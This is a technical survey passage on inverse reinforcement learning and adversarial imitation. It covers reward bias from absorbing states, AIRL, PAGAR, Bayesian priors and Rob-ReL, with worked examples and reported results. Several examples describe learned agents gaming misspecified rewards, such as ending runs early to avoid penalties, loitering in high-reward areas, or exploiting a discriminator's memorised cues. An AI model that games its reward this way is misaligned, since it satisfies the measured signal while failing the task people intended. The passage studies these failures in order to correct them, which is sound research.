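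When a run can end early, the sign of even a constant reward strongly affects the agent's decisions. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it rewards the agent for every extra step, while log D, another common choice, is always negative and penalizes every step. Both problems arise because the usual implementations give zero reward after a run ends.

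The table gives undiscounted totals for two tasks. In one, the robot should finish quickly, and in the other it should stay upright for 100 steps.

| Behavior | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in 10 steps, D = 0.5 | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| Linger for 100 steps, D = 0.2 | 22.3 | −160.9 | −138.6 |
| Stay upright for 100 steps, D = 0.5 | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
| Fall after 10 steps, D = 0.2 | 2.2 | −16.1 | −13.9 |

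Lingering earns more than finishing under the positive reward, although the discriminator correctly rates lingering as unlike the expert, and falling earns more than staying upright under the negative reward. The difference of the two logarithms ranks both pairs correctly. Early in training, however, the discriminator may give D = 0.2 for everything an unskilled agent does. The agent then receives a total reward of −13.9 if it falls after 10 steps and −138.6 if it continues to step 100. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents with this reward commonly learn to end the run early instead of imitating the expert.

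They also constructed a case where even the best discriminator rewards delay. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from 2 back to 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator between them gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's discounted return is 1.78, while the second agent's is 2.44.

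The sign of the reward alone can make an agent appear to imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, without training it or using demonstrations. They then trained an agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavior cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned anything about the expert's reward. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

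They fix this by continuing each run after it ends. The agent enters an absorbing state, which it can't leave, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. Over 100 steps, a robot that finishes in 10 also collects the reward for the remaining 90. If D = 0.5 throughout, its total is 69.3, compared with 22.3 for lingering. With log D as the reward, a robot that falls spends 90 steps in a state that the upright expert never enters. If D is 0.01 there, its total drops from −16.1 to about −431. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

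The problem also affects methods without a discriminator. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that IQ-Learn, a later method that learns values directly, doesn't treat absorbing states properly, and that assuming they are worth zero can bring back the same bias. LS-IQ instead computes the value of the absorbing state as r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward per step there. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step.

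Many researchers avoid the issue in tests by making every run equally long. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) fixed runs at 1,000 steps for simulated robots, but not for small arcade games, where fixed lengths significantly hurt performance. They also searched for a better way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. A language model wrote and combined candidate formulas, and the search kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert's behavior. The best formula outperformed the standard ones in environments that the search had not used. However, it was selected only for imitation, so we can't infer from its performance whether the resulting reward would be useful in a changed environment.

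### Recovering a reward with AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to keep the contest and still end up with a reward. Their method, AIRL, builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Only f has to be learned, because π is already available. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximizes f plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model.

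When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2 everywhere. But now this means that exp(f(s, a)) equals the expert's probability of taking a in s, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This difference is the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the expert's overall prospects in that state. The function f still varies even though the discriminator's output is constant.

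The advantage is still a poor reward to take elsewhere. It is the log-probability reward from the example with the swapped rooms, under which a planner keeps doing what the expert did. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The aim is for h to absorb the potential shaping, so that g is left with the task. They proved that at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the expert's value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

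- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Actions have deterministic outcomes.
- Every state is linked to every other through shared predecessors, the condition that Cao and colleagues also use.
- The expert follows the entropy model exactly.

The proof identifies what shaping g could contain. Two state-only rewards that explain the same expert can differ only by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Since neither reward depends on the action, this difference can't either, so all the states reachable in one move from s must have the same potential. If these links connect every state to every other, the potential is constant everywhere. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all possible transitions must depend only on the state too.

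Restricting the reward to states hurts performance when the true reward also depends on actions. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose reward includes a penalty for large actions, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2. Demonstrations from several environments can also produce a transferable reward. Villin and colleagues need fewer demonstrations because they first cycle through the available environments, then choose the ones that most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

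A state-only reward is also no protection against the delivery robot's carpet reward, because carpet is a property of the state.

### Transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tried random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward and was optimal under new transition probabilities. The version whose reward could depend on actions did only slightly better than random behavior under those new probabilities.

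They then changed two simulated robot tasks between training and testing. In the first, a point moves through a maze to a goal and has to pass a wall, going left around it in training and right around it in the test. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The other inferred rewards encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

In the second task, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward, so the inferred reward led to the right kind of movement but far from the best performance. An earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories scored −43.4 with a state-only reward, so making the reward depend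 only on state isn't enough by itself.

GAIL scored −58.8 on the same task, a result that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites as a dramatic demonstration of AIRL's advantage. But Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy rather than training a new agent on its discriminator, which they considered unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 everywhere at the optimum.

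Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Does Latent Context Help?*, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 kilometers wide and inferred rewards from the ships' routes. They then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The table gives the share of test voyages on which the new agent reached its goal.

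| Frozen reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 80.9% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 61.7% |
| AIRL with an unrestricted reward | 59.1% |
| Linear maximum entropy reward | 38.5% at its peak, then 17.5% |
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |

The state-only reward did best, which supports Fu and colleagues, but GAIL's discriminator was still useful. A plausible reason is that GAIL had not matched the ships' behavior. It predicted their moves less well than behavior cloning did, which left differences for the discriminator to detect. The theorem about a constant reward applies only to a learner that has fully succeeded. GAIL's result varied more between training runs than the result of either version of AIRL, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points over three runs.

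The linear reward got worse with more training because the agent learned to loiter in high-reward areas, like the delivery robot on its carpet. But in a different test, which decoded a complete route from each reward, the linear reward gave the most realistic paths, while unrestricted AIRL's were at least 12 times too long. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to evaluate a reward. Their transfer test used new ships and journeys but kept the same map and rules of movement, so it is easier than transfer to a maze with moved walls.

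### Discriminators that use irrelevant features

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the discriminator as automatically selecting the most informative statistics for comparing real and simulated behavior. This helps when all the differences between the two matter, but in imitation the most informative difference may be unrelated to the task.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain why this gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can recognize the learner by its clumsiness. Once the learner performs the task competently, the discriminator has to rely on whatever other differences remain.

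In their clearest test, Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 demonstrations by people controlling the arm. The agent earned one point for each step on which the block was lifted, up to 200. The comparison method, GAIL with early stopping, restarts a run once the learner starts to look like the expert, so that successful behavior remains rare in the learner's data. Its score fell from about 165 to about 30 when the researchers added a blue and a green block that played no part in the task.

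The discriminator had memorized the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks in the demonstrations. It classified a run as the expert's if the run began from one of these arrangements and as the learner's otherwise, however well the arm performed. Two checks support this explanation. The learner performed much better when its training runs also started from the 100 demonstrated arrangements. The discriminator also classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's, with outputs below 0.5, while its outputs for the original demonstrations approached 1.

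General methods against overfitting can't fully solve this, because the discriminator has to detect where the red block is and can locate the other blocks the same way. Żołna and colleagues instead collected the first 10 frames of each expert and learner run, which contain no task behavior. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart at least half the time, it must be using something irrelevant, and training reverses its objective on them until it no longer can. With this constraint, the agent scored about 180 despite the extra blocks. It also coped when the gripper was a different color in the demonstrations. The constraint wasn't enough by itself, since the score dropped to about 10 without random changes to the images' color, cropping and rotation.

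The method works only if the irrelevant difference is visible before the task begins, as block positions and gripper colors are. The delivery expert's preference for carpet isn't visible that early, because all of the robot's trips can start from the same spot and the carpet comes later.

Other remedies also need someone to specify what is irrelevant. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) trains a network to give the same description of a scene before and after random visual changes, and uses these descriptions for imitation. The designer chooses the changes to suit the expected mismatch, such as a difference in lighting. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) penalizes the discriminator for using features that aren't consistently linked to the expert, much as Ovinnikov and colleagues did with separate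 groups of demonstrations. It warns that a learner guided by misleading features may converge on behavior that is meaningless for the task.

### Training a new agent on a learned reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the reward and used it to train a new, randomly initialized agent. They learned their rewards from simulated preferences between pairs of short clips rather than from a discriminator. As in adversarial imitation learning, though, the reward and the original agent were trained together, and the agent's behavior determined the data used to train the reward.

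On Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new agents on each reward. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. They suggest that a skilled agent mostly produces clips of good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out bad, where the reward is least reliable. The same explanation should apply to adversarial imitation, since a discriminator from late in training has trained mostly against a competent learner.

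A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, with rewards for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and the learned reward sometimes had falsely high values there. Some new agents trained on this reward went there and earned almost nothing under the true reward, although others did better than the original agents. When trained on the average of five separately learned rewards, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because the false peaks differ between rewards and averaging lowers them.

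Neither finding is universal. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, training the original agent for longer didn't harm new agents, and McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies for small problems may not work on large ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. New agents performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance fell when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as that agent, which would rule out using the reward to train a more capable agent for longer.

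One model in the Arctic study extended unrestricted AIRL with a separate adjustment for each ship. The policy trained alongside its reward reached its goal on only 4.2% of voyages, while new agents trained on the frozen reward succeeded on 59.2%. Someone judging this reward by the original policy would have rejected a fairly good reward.

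## Acting on a set of rewards instead of one

McKinney and colleagues improved their retrained agents by averaging five learned rewards, which helped because the rewards had different errors. Similarly, when many rewards fit the same demonstrations, a learner can keep a large share of them instead of selecting one, and look for a policy that does well across them. The learner then has to decide which rewards to keep and what to do when they disagree.

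### Task-aligned rewards

Zhou and Li (2024) argue in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL focuses too much on fitting the demonstrations and too little on the underlying task. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking of all policies that places every acceptable policy at least as high as every unacceptable one. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable policy.

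In the training building of the delivery example, the carpeted route, E = (1, 0.9), and the bare corridor, B = (1, 0.1), are acceptable, and wandering, A = (0, 0.1), is not. Suppose the reward gives weight 1 − c to delivery and c to carpet, with c between 0 and 1. B then scores 1 − c higher than A, so the reward is task-aligned for every c below 1. The carpet reward, with c = 1, is misaligned because B and A tie. It would be misaligned even if the expert cared only about carpet, because the definition of task alignment doesn't involve the expert's own reward.

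Alignment also depends on which policies are available. In the new building, delivering scores 1 − c and loitering scores c, so only rewards with c below 0.5 are aligned. The weights (0.4, 0.6) are therefore misaligned there, even though they are task-aligned in the training building.

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) used a weaker definition. Scores at the top of the range had to guarantee success and scores at the bottom had to guarantee failure, but scores in between could go either way. The carpet reward passes this test in the training building because its highest-scoring behavior, E, delivers the parcel. The weaker definition is sufficient for a robot that finds the best policy, but a robot that stops training early may end up with a score in the middle of the range, where neither success nor failure is guaranteed.

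### How PAGAR works

PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward) is Zhou and Li's method for learning a policy without deciding which reward is aligned. It starts from a standard IRL score for each reward r,

J(r) = U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π)

where U_r(E) is the average return of the demonstrations under r and U_r(π) is the return of a policy π. (Some versions include an entropy bonus.) Ordinary IRL selects the reward with the highest J. PAGAR keeps every reward with J(r) ≥ δ, where δ is a threshold that the designer chooses. Lowering δ admits rewards that fit the demonstrations less well.

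The regret of a policy under r is its shortfall from the best policy for that reward:

regret(π, r) = max_π′ U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret over the retained rewards is as small as possible. Computing regret requires the best policy for each reward, so PAGAR trains a second policy, the antagonist, to stand in for it. The policy that the robot will eventually use is the protagonist. Each round has three steps:

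1. Train the antagonist by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using its own runs and the antagonist's.
3. Adjust the reward to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if J(r) falls below δ.

In the third step, PAGAR's reward has to separate the expert from the learner, as GAIL's does, but it also has to expose a weakness in the protagonist that another policy could correct.

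This can help the delivery robot that is too heavy for carpet and so can only use B or A. For a carpet weight of c, the demonstrations score 1 − 0.1c and B scores 1 − 0.9c, so J = 0.8c. Ordinary IRL again selects the carpet reward, c = 1, and the robot may wander. With δ = 0.4, PAGAR keeps every c from 0.5 to 1. B has no regret under any of these rewards, while A has a regret of 0.5 when c is 0.5. The robot therefore delivers by the bare corridor, as it does for any δ below 0.8.

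This works as long as one reward in the set assigns different values to A and B, because the others assign them the same value. The rewards don't have to be consistent with each other.

### When the rewards disagree

The new building is harder because the retained rewards favor different actions. When demonstrations come from another environment, PAGAR compares their return with that of the best policy in the new one. For the delivery robot, this gives

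J = 1 − 0.1c − max(1 − c, c)

J reaches its maximum of 0.45 at c = 0.5, where the robot is indifferent between delivering and loitering. The table shows what PAGAR does instead. PAGAR's policies choose at random, and the last column gives their loss under the true reward, (1, 0).

| δ | Carpet weights kept | How often the robot delivers | Worst regret in the set | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
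| 0.2 | 0.22 to 0.73 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.91 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| −0.1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always delivering would give the robot a large regret under the carpet-heavy rewards, and always loitering would give it a large regret under the delivery-heavy ones, so PAGAR splits the robot's time to balance these regrets. Except for the tie at δ = 0.45, the robot delivers at most 55% of the time at any δ. Raising δ from 0 to 0.2 nearly halves the worst regret in the set, but only because the set no longer contains the true reward. The robot's behavior and its true loss stay the same.

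Zhou and Li's worked example is more favorable to acting on a set of rewards. A robot makes one choice at the start, and the task is to visit each of two states with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. The robot succeeds only if it chooses the second action with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. The best-fitting reward, with a J of about 2.8, puts all its weight on one of the two states. Its optimal policy always chooses the second action and reaches the other state less than 25% of the time. The minimax-regret policy succeeds for any δ below 1.1.

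That task suits PAGAR because the robot has to randomize. The return is linear in the probability of each action, so a policy that maximizes a single reward will choose the same action every time unless the two actions are exactly tied. Balancing regrets produces a mixture much more naturally. But a mixture doesn't help a user who wants every parcel delivered.

### Testing the conditions

Zhou and Li first prove a result for a finite number of policies. Suppose n policies are acceptable, and the learner keeps every reward under which at most k policies score at least as high as the expert. If at least one of these rewards is aligned, then a policy is acceptable whenever, under every reward kept, fewer than n policies score at least as high as it does. An unacceptable policy cannot meet this condition, because all n acceptable policies score higher than it does under an aligned reward.

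If k is below n, a suitable policy exists, because the expert's own policy qualifies. But choosing k this way requires knowing how many policies are acceptable. Most robots can also follow infinitely many policies, so the practical method uses the threshold δ.

The corresponding guarantee for δ comes from a bound on regret. The best policy for any retained reward outscores the demonstrations by at most −δ. The policy whose runs most resemble the demonstrations still differs from them by some distance W. If a reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, this policy scores at most LW below the demonstrations, so its regret is at most LW − δ. PAGAR minimizes the worst regret, so its policy's worst regret is at most the largest such bound in the set.

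If this worst regret is smaller than the gap between the best score and the lowest score an acceptable policy can get under some aligned reward in the set, the learned policy must be acceptable. Zhou and Li's conditions ensure that the regret is below this gap for every aligned reward in the set, and a stricter version places the policy near the top of the task's ranking. Zhou and Li expect the conditions to hold more easily for tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, because aligned and misaligned rewards then tend to differ more.

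They also think it reasonable to assume that the expert's policy has low regret throughout the set. This is plausible in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, but in a new environment that policy may be unavailable or a bad choice. In the new building with δ = 0, even the best mixture has a worst regret of 0.45. If an acceptable robot has to deliver at least 90% of the time, the gap is at most 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

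A lower δ makes the set more likely to contain an aligned reward, but it also admits more rewards under which the policy might do badly. Zhou and Li's stricter theorem favors a δ close to the maximum of J, but in their worked example, such a δ fails because it makes the set too small. These results are compatible because the theorem assumes that the set contains an aligned reward, though the demonstrations don't show whether that assumption holds.

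Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy does. This is sensible, but it requires someone to judge whether the policy has done the task, which is information beyond the demonstrations. When the bounds on demonstrators' errors are unknown, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* similarly recommends declaring loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. It then selects one reward with its largest-gap rule, whereas PAGAR continues to use the whole set.

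### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in two small mazes where objects change position every episode and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. The agent scores nothing unless it reaches the target. They built one version of PAGAR on GAIL and another on VAIL, a variant of GAIL that restricts the information available to the discriminator. Both versions learned good policies from ten demonstrations with relatively little training. The VAIL version also learned much faster than VAIL itself from a single demonstration.

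They then used ten demonstrations from one maze to train agents in two variants of it and in a maze with four rooms. PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn in these mazes. Zhou and Li call this setting zero-shot because the agents received no new demonstrations, although they did practice in the new mazes. The agents still had to reach a target, so this is the kind of success-or-failure task that Zhou and Li expected to suit the method.

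These results are encouraging for transfer, but they don't show why PAGAR did better. The antagonist's runs also help train the protagonist, and this extra experience could explain part of the improvement. Training a GAIL agent with a second policy but without the search for high-regret rewards could separate the effect of the extra experience from that of the search.

On simulated walking and running robots, PAGAR's final policies performed about as well as those of f-IRL, another IRL method, but took fewer iterations to train. The reduction was largest on Ant and Walker2d.

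For offline learning, where the agent can't practice, Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with RECOIL, an existing method. The learner had expert demonstrations and a second dataset of random behavior. The table gives average scores over four runs and their spread.

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
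| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The largest gain was 12 points, on HalfCheetah, but RECOIL's results there varied by more than that. PAGAR's consistency was a clearer effect, with all four runs scoring about the same. There was no gain on Walker2d. All these tests used the robots' original environments, so they measure imitation and are weak evidence about misaligned rewards.

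### Best case, worst case and average case

PAGAR prepares for the worst reward in its set. Lazzati and Metelli describe three ways to choose a policy for a new environment when many rewards fit:

- Best-case methods plan with any reward from the feasible set, which works if it happens to be close enough to the expert's.
- Worst-case methods minimize the largest loss over the set.
- Average-case methods assign a weight to each reward and minimize the average loss.

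They place most popular IRL methods, including maximum entropy, in the first group. They put margin maximization in a separate but closely related group of heuristics because its justification is mainly limited to imitation.

Worst-case planning tends to be overcautious, and it can also give every policy an infinite worst-case loss because the feasible set is unbounded. In the delivery robot's new building, always delivering loses k under the reward (0, k), always loitering loses k under (k, 0), and both rewards fit the demonstrations however large k is. The designer therefore has to bound the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli note that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces. Finding the worst reward is also computationally hard in general.

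Averaging over rewards dates back to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the learner believes before seeing any behavior. It then assumes the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. A larger α means a more reliable expert. Bayes' rule combines the prior with this model of the expert to produce a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to rewards that make the demonstrated actions likely.

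To act on this distribution, the learner only needs its mean. For a reward with weights w, the value of a policy is w · μ(π). Averaging over rewards gives w̄ · μ(π), where w̄ is the average weight vector. The average loss is then

average of the best possible values − w̄ · μ(π)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the learner minimizes its average loss by maximizing w̄ · μ(π), which is ordinary planning with the average reward. The same argument works for a table of rewards and in a new environment.

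Ramachandran and Amir also showed that, when the expert's complete policy is known and optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. This prior puts most of its probability on rewards close to zero, which corresponds to the algorithm's penalty on their absolute values. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean to the most probable reward because IRL posteriors usually have several peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest.

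The mean is hard to calculate exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves at random between neighboring rewards on a grid and accepts moves to more probable rewards more often. It saves time by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward and recalculating it only when a move makes another policy better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a newer sampler, ValueWalk, and compares it with PolicyWalk on control tasks.

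In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method got closer to the true reward and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, which favors a method that models mistakes. One had not finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The policies were also compared in the same environments where the demonstrators had acted.

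### A uniform prior still has preferences

The prior lets the designer add knowledge that the demonstrations lack. For a robot looking for a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favors either very high or very low rewards in each state. For a dungeon game, they use one that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

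If the designer knows nothing, an obvious choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this uniform prior favors some policies before the learner has seen any behavior. Their example has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep the agent there but may have different rewards.

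Suppose the agent is very patient, so the one-time reward for moving hardly matters. It should stay in state 1 only if the reward for staying exceeds both rewards available in state 2. Under a uniform prior, these three rewards are independent and identically distributed, so staying is best with probability 1/3 and moving is best with probability 2/3. Each of the two policies that stay has probability 1/6, and each of the two that move has probability 1/3.

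The delivery example shows another way a uniform prior isn't neutral. Suppose each weight is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the expert is optimal, the lead over B requires w_c ≥ 0, and the lead over A requires w_d ≥ −0.8w_c. The remaining weights average w_d = 0.28 and w_c = 0.55, so the robot loiters in the new building. If the designer records a delivery as 2 instead of 1, the averages become w_d = 0.39 and w_c = 0.53. Delivering is then worth 0.79, so the robot delivers. The demonstration is the same, but a uniform prior over weights represents different beliefs when the units change.

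Lazzati and Metelli limit the values that rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves. For an optimal expert, they also adjust these limits for each policy. The resulting prior makes every deterministic policy of an optimal expert equally likely. Corresponding results hold for the two models of a noisy expert, as long as the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability.

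One can object that people choose their policies because of their rewards, so a prior over rewards is the more natural starting point. If the expert's reward were uniform between −1 and 1, moving to state 2 would be more common, and the original prior would be correct. Lazzati and Metelli use their own prior as a mathematical tool for weighting policies equally, without claiming that experts' rewards follow it, and they acknowledge that it may not weight policies equally in a different environment. For optimal experts, they also prove that the uniform prior treats all deterministic policies equally on average if the transition probabilities are themselves uniformly random, so the bias they identify is specific to the environment.

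### Average rewards that replay the expert

With these priors, no sampling is necessary, because Lazzati and Metelli derive simple formulas for the average reward, or centroid. For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, any feasible reward has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s, a)

where V is the expert's value function and g is the cost of deviating from the expert's action once. This cost is zero for the expert's action and lies between 0 and some limit C for the others. V can be positive or negative within symmetric limits, so it averages to zero. The average of g for the other actions is C/2. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visits.

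For an entropy-regularized expert, averaging removes the value terms from Cao and colleagues' formula and leaves log π(a | s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the average is log π(a | s) minus the log probability of the most common action.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the model of the expert is right, any policy that is optimal for one of these averages in the original environment is also optimal there for the expert's true reward. The averages are also easy to compute. For an optimal expert, the learner only has to record which action the expert took in each visited state. If the expert visits 50 states, each with a probability of at least 0.1 per run, their bound guarantees that about 70 sufficiently long runs are enough to find the exact average with 95% confidence.

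A learner needs far more data from an entropy-regularized expert because it has to estimate probabilities. With 50 states and five actions, none rarer than 5%, the worst-case bound for getting every reward within 0.1 is about 31 million runs. Rare actions greatly increase the data needed when the reward depends on the logarithms of their probabilities.

In a new environment, both averages tend to make the robot repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli illustrated this on a 10-by-10 grid where an expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, the arrow actions worked in reverse. They compared the policy for the average reward with one designed to match the expert's original visits to states and actions as closely as possible. The two policies were similar, but the matching policy gives more weight to states the expert visited often, whereas the average reward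 treats all visited states alike.

A smaller example shows when replaying fails. Suppose the expert presses "right" in three cells and then stays in a fourth. In the new grid, "right" moves the robot left, and the cells to the left of the start are unvisited. Under the average reward, the robot earns 1 each time it presses "right" in one of the first three cells or stays in the fourth. In an unvisited cell, any of the five actions earns 1/5, because the learner has no evidence of which one the expert would take there.

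The robot could walk to the fourth cell, earning nothing for three steps and then 1 per step. It could also press "right" in the first cell, step back from the unvisited cell, and repeat.

| Discount factor | Walk to the fourth cell and stay | Keep pressing "right" in the first cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | 17.15 | 12.21 |

If the expert wanted to be in the fourth cell, the robot should walk there with either discount factor, but with 0.7 it moves back and forth at the start. If the expert wanted to press "right", the robot with a discount factor of 0.95 makes the mistake. The average can't resolve this because it combines rewards for being in a cell with rewards for taking an action.

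Fu and colleagues designed AIRL's state-only reward to avoid the logarithmic reward. Lazzati and Metelli argue that, without AIRL's extra assumptions, the logarithmic reward minimizes the average loss. But their argument depends on the prior, and a reward with a low average loss can still fail on the actual task.

The formulas work only for problems with a separate table entry for each state and action. In a building where every room is new, every action would have the same average reward, so the robot would have no reason to deliver the parcel. A reward based on features such as delivery and carpet would still apply there.

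### Reporting how wrong the answer could be

Averaging the feasible rewards always produces a policy, even when those rewards disagree completely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a worst-case method instead. The designer specifies the intended use of the reward and a loss for each possible answer. The learner chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set and reports that loss. If the loss is too large, the feedback is insufficient for the intended use.

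Abbeel and Ng's feature matching already takes this worst-case approach to imitation, since it protects the learner against every reward of bounded size. When the goal is to output a reward, the one with the best worst case may lie outside the feasible set, because it only has to be close to every feasible reward and need not explain the demonstrations itself.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers one use, which is estimating how much better one policy is than another. It can combine demonstrations by nearly optimal experts with comparisons between runs or between policies. Let m and M be the smallest and largest differences in return between the two policies under any feasible reward. The algorithm answers with the midpoint,

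(M + m)/2

and this answer is wrong by at most (M − m)/2. Any other answer would be further from one end of the range. The calculation is manageable because each piece of feedback places a convex constraint on the reward, and the difference in return is linear.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the required data and computing steps grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint with some slack. Declaring an expert exactly optimal violates this assumption, because no reward can make an expert better than optimal. The guarantee therefore requires allowing each demonstration to be somewhat suboptimal.

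The example used to illustrate Rob-ReL is a three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles. A person named Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the learner doesn't know the values. It must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, using one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between runs. The feasible differences range from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

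The estimate was fairly close here, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. Reporting only 0.2 would hide this uncertainty. The experiment also used exact policies and transition probabilities, so its error range doesn't account for sampling error.

Suppose the designer wants to know how much better it is for the delivery robot to deliver than to loiter in the new building. With a carpet weight of c, the difference is 1 − 2c, and the training demonstration is consistent with any c from 0 to 1. Rob-ReL would return 0 with a maximum error of 1, from which the designer can see that the demonstration doesn't settle the question.

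More demonstrations may or may not narrow the range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible set if its declared bound is smaller than the share of its time spent on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. The rewards sum to one here, so the bounds are small. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its time on others, a bound below 0.003 is enough. Another trip over the same carpet adds no new pairs, so it doesn't meet this condition and may not help.

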